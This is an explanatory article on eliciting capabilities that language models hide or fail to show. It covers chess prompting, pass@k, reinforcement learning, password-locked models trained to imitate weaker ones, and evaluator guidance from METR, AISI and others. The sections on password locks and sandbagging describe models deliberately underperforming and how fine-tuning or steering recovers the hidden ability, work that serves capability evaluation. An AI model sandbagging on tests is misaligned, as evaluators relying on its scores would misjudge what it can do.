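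In *Structured but Silent* (2026), classifiers could identify from four models' activations which kinds of capability a user's request called for. The models did worse when they had to name those kinds in words, but the paper notes that they answered one fixed prompt with four examples and might do better with other prompts or further training.

### ChatGPT's chess in two formats

In 2023, ChatGPT was known for playing illegal chess moves. One player tested the GPT-3.5 version in ordinary conversation, and it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. The player then tried a special opening prompt and sent the full game record with every message. With these changes, ChatGPT checkmated its opponent on move 19 of one game and move 22 of another, the second against Stockfish at about 850 Elo. Two games against stronger Stockfish settings reached moves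 20 and 33 before ChatGPT tried an illegal move. The player estimated its strength at about 1000 Elo.

Six games are too few for a reliable rating. But a model that didn't know the rules could hardly have played 19 or more legal moves in each of four games, so the conversational format had hidden a real ability.

Some users also gave GPT-3.5 the current position in a compact notation, or had it draw the board, so that it would not have to work out the position from the moves. It still made mistakes, perhaps because its training data contained far more game records than diagrams. Someone who had tried only these methods might have concluded that the model couldn't play.

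A similar thing happened with GPT-4o in 2024. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarizes tests by the blogger Dynomight, who had found that most language models played chess terribly and that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the exception. Dynomight then got GPT-4o to play almost as well as that model by changing the prompt. The two changes that helped most were including three example game records, each with a suitable reply, and having GPT-4o repeat all the previous moves before adding its own.

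Three examples can't teach a model to play chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill. But the gain doesn't show that it had been imitating a weak player. Repeating the moves may have helped it keep track of the board, or may have made its output look more like the game records it had learned from. Either would help even if its estimate of the player's skill stayed the same.

### Chess in 2026

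Published results for newer models vary widely with the test. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed two chess leaderboards in April. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the game-continuation leaderboard with a rating of 1810, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the reasoning leaderboard with 1869. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of another leaderboard from July, also ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, but with a rating of 1149. An AI model wrote that summary, so its figures need checking. The 720-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's two ratings may also come largely from the pools of opponents, since ratings from different pools are not comparable.

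Other tests have found weak play. *LLM Chess* (2025) reports that many leading models struggled to finish games or win consistently against a weak opponent, and that models that reason before answering did clearly better. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat the Maia network for 1100-rated players, and some lost to a player that moved at random.

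*Chess Puzzles*, published by the research organization Epoch AI in December 2025, has 100 new positions, each with a single best move. At the time, no leading model solved as many as 40% of them. Five human players tried samples of about 20 puzzles, which were slightly harder than the full set. The two best players, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and a player rated 1700 solved 47%.

An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often ran out of tokens before submitting a move, so some of the models' failures on these puzzles had nothing to do with chess. Epoch AI changed the test so that a model that runs out must give an answer, then reran it on every model it could. Scores were broadly similar, so these failures had not distorted the overall results much, but they could still matter for a particular model.

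Extra help can also make a result look better than it is. According to *ChessBench*, the share of legal moves by Claude Opus rose from 8% to 73% when the prompt listed all the legal moves. A program that chose from the list at random would make legal moves 100% of the time, so we can't infer much from the 73% about how well Claude Opus understands the position. The summary nevertheless presents the increase as confirmation that the model's main problem is working out which moves are legal.

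### What each method can show

The table compares six ways of looking for ability that a model's ordinary outputs don't show. Lowering the temperature removes occasional errors and can be combined with most of them.

| Method | What a gain shows | What a failure may mean | How it could teach or mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a stronger author | The model could already do better | It ignores the description, or already does its best | The description may include advice on the task |
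| Give strong examples | The model could already do better, if the examples don't explain how | The examples are unclear or in an unfamiliar format | The model may copy a method or an answer |
| Sample many times | The right answer has a meaningful probability | The right answer is rare in this context | It teaches nothing, but guesses can look like ability |
| Steer the activations | The weights already support better answers | The vector, layer or strength is wrong | A vector fitted to the answers may carry information about them |
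| Fine-tune lightly | The ability was present, or within easy reach | The demonstrations are poor, or too hard for the model to imitate | The demonstrations may teach facts and procedures |
| Use reinforcement learning | Training can make success more frequent | The model never found a success to reward | Long training may build new procedures |

An evaluator can judge whether a method taught the model the ability by comparing how much information the method supplied with how much the model improved. Karvonen's skill vector supplied nothing about the position on the board, unlike the retraining of Maia-2's output layer, which used the correct moves.

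Large gains from fine-tuning are often ambiguous for this reason. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chess, and it came close to much larger reasoning models. The smaller model may already have had unused chess ability, or the training may have taught it to play. Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability that a model has, as it did with GPT-3.5's chess in one case in Chapman's tests.

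### The right answer in a hundred tries

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries.

A user with 100 answers, of which about five are right, would still have to pick one. Choosing one at random gives a 5% chance of success, the same as asking once. A majority vote fails if any wrong answer comes up more often than the right one. For a programming problem with good tests, a program can run all 100 answers and keep one that passes, so pass@100 is close to what a user could get in practice. In chess, checking the answers would require a strong engine, and a user who had one would not need the model.

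A high pass@k can also come from guessing. In a position with 30 legal moves, a program that picks one at random has a 3.3% chance of finding the best move. In 100 tries, it has a 96.6% chance of finding that move at least once.

The average success rate across problems can also be misleading. A model that solves 5% of problems on the first try might have a 5% chance on every problem, or it might always solve 5% of the problems and never solve the rest. Its pass@100 would be 99.4% in the first case and 5% in the second, so evaluators need to calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results.

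Even 100 failures leave some doubt about whether a model can do a task. A model with a 3% chance of success per try would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at maths and programming. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If this training only makes existing ability more reliable, the base model's first answers understate its ability by a wide margin. But the improved scores are a poor guide to the base model's ability if the training adds new ability.

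In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 tries. The base models were also already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

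A model can reach a correct maths answer by guessing or through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 school maths questions that the base model solved on fewer than 5% of its tries. The model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can produce, and don't claim that it measures practical usefulness.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argued in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that falling pass@k scores do not rule out new ability. Training typically samples about eight answers to each problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which may lower pass@256 on other problems. In their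 experiment, first-try accuracy on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also found that early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success among the eight samples, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

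This is good evidence that the overall decline doesn't prove that nothing new was learned, but it is weaker evidence that the ability was new. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the base model could probably already solve some of the "unsolvable" problems on rare attempts. Sampling the unchanged base model another 256 times per problem would show how many of them it solves by luck alone.

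Other work supports both sides. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a significant one by the end, and argues that training created them. But if each version of the model was reading its own answers, the features might have been inactive at first only because the early versions rarely wrote the kind of reasoning that activates them. Running an early version on text written by the final version would test this.

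*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that in arithmetic, training changes the probabilities of final outputs but not the model's internal representations of reasoning errors. In February, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) had described the question as fundamental and unresolved, and later results have not settled it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves steps the model can already do, which it then combines into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 tries, so it has less than a 1% chance of solving it in 256 tries. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem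 on 36% of tries.

The training can be described as only making the model more reliable, since it could already do every step, or as enabling it to solve a problem it would almost never have solved before. An evaluator who wants to know what someone could do with the model doesn't need to choose between these descriptions, but does need to know whether that person could carry out the training.

Neither side disputes that training can add ability when the information comes from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems it could solve.

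### Models with a password

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding a known ability. They trained a strong model to give strong answers when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated one with 1 billion parameters. The password works like the rating input of a chess model, and an evaluator without it sees only the weak answers.

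They then tried to recover the strong performance without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs and solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because each demonstration carries less information and is easier to memorize.

One solved problem can't teach a model to program. It can, however, tell the model which of its two ways of answering to use, much as a few careful functions can change what a code model predicts about the next one. This also explains why the effect spread. Demonstrations in one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. (Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked ones did not work well.)

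Recovery was incomplete in several cases:

- **Weak demonstrations.** Answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised performance above that model's own level but often left it far below what the password gave.
- **Demonstrations the model couldn't imitate well.** When the task was to explain the bug in a program, performance never reached the level with the password, however many reference explanations the researchers used.
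- **Rewards without demonstrations.** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It did much worse on maths, where the model imitated such a weak author that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

How a model acquires the lock also affects how hard it is to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a simple task with the lock already in the data. These took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as networks that acquired the lock through later fine-tuning, though all the locked networks eventually unlocked. This is relevant to chess and code models, which learn to imitate weak authors during their original training.

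*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods on models with hidden abilities. Prompting and fine-tuning could both bring the abilities out, but steering failed even though the models had them. In August 2026, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reported that a different form of steering worked as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice tasks, with more limited success on code. Fine-tuning on correct answers is still the most widely used approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

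Such experiments also matter because a model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

### What evaluators recommend

METR (2024), a research organization that tests AI models, published guidelines for its evaluations, which are meant to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. An evaluator improves the model's performance on practice tasks, then measures it on separate test tasks.

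METR sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability and are easy to fix in a way that works across tasks. Examples are refusals, cut-off instructions, and handing in an answer without checking it when there is plenty of time left. The evaluator should fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator should try to reduce them on the practice tasks but leave any that appear in the test.
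- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of tokens. The evaluator can treat them as spurious, or try to fix the most important ones in practice and accept the rest.

By these standards, bugs that a model writes because the surrounding code looks careless would be spurious failures if a small change removed them on nearly every task. Until someone finds that change, the bugs look like real failures. METR describes its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds behave as expected.

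In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which recommends setting a baseline, running a small pilot, keeping test material out of the practice data, and reporting methods that failed as well as those that worked. AISI's methods include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticize one another. AISI cites research suggesting that such techniques can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. However, some of that improvement comes from the tools rather than the network.

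The most detailed recent guidance is *Best Practice* (2026) from NAAIMES, an international network with ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. *Best Practice* suggests dividing the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for choosing prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. It warns that choosing settings on the items used for the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes.

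Separate sets prevent an evaluator from mistaking a lucky prompt for an improvement, but they make the final score less precise. A test of 100 items might leave only 25 for the final score. If the model gets half of them right, the standard error is 10 percentage points. NAAIMES notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the company serving the model and whether its safeguards were on. Two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, and one version may perform worse. Evaluators should read transcripts of failures and investigate large differences from published scores.

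### A procedure with controls

An evaluator could combine this guidance with the experiments on predictors as follows.

1. **Define the question.** State the ability, who might use it, and what they could do to the model. Someone who can only write prompts has fewer options than someone who can change the weights.
2. **Divide the items** into sets for exploration, tuning and the final score. Keep related items together, so that training on one doesn't give away the answer to another.
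3. **Look for failures unrelated to the task,** such as missing answers, refusals and formatting errors, by reading transcripts.
4. **Vary the apparent author.** Give the same problems after strong, weak and neutral examples. Include irrelevant text of the same length as a control.
5. **Vary the sampling.** Compare temperature 1 with low temperature, and report first-try accuracy alongside pass@k. Add the score with whatever method of choosing an answer a real user would have.
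6. **Steer the model,** and compare the result with that of random vectors of the same length.
7. **Fine-tune on an increasing number of good demonstrations.** Apply the same training to a similar network that should lack the ability. If both improve equally, the training is probably teaching. As another control, train on weak answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even this slightly improved performance on two of their four tasks, so a small gain doesn't show that the good answers mattered.
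8. **Test the procedure itself.** Ask a colleague to hide the ability in a copy of the model with a password, then see how much of it the procedure recovers. METR suggests a check of this kind.
9. **Report every method,** including those that failed, and show how the best score changed with effort.

The eighth step lets the evaluator estimate how much a failure should count. If the procedure recovers the hidden ability in nine locked copies out of ten, a failure on the original model is fairly strong evidence that the ability is missing. This assumes that the ability would be about as easy to find in the original as in the copies, which Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons to doubt. In real models, whether an ability appears may depend on context in more complicated ways than whether a password is present. The ability may also be harder to draw out than in the researchers' models, which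 were specially trained to do the task well.

The procedure's result is a lower bound on the model's ability, because a better prompt, vector or set of demonstrations could always raise the score. Changing a model's weights or activations may well bring out more than users could reach with prompts, and *Reference-Grafting* cites an argument that this gives an upper estimate of the model's ability. But the result is still only the best that the evaluator's methods achieved. As *The Elicitation Game* points out, researchers have sometimes brought out a model's hidden abilities long after its release, and an evaluation can't include methods that nobody has invented yet.
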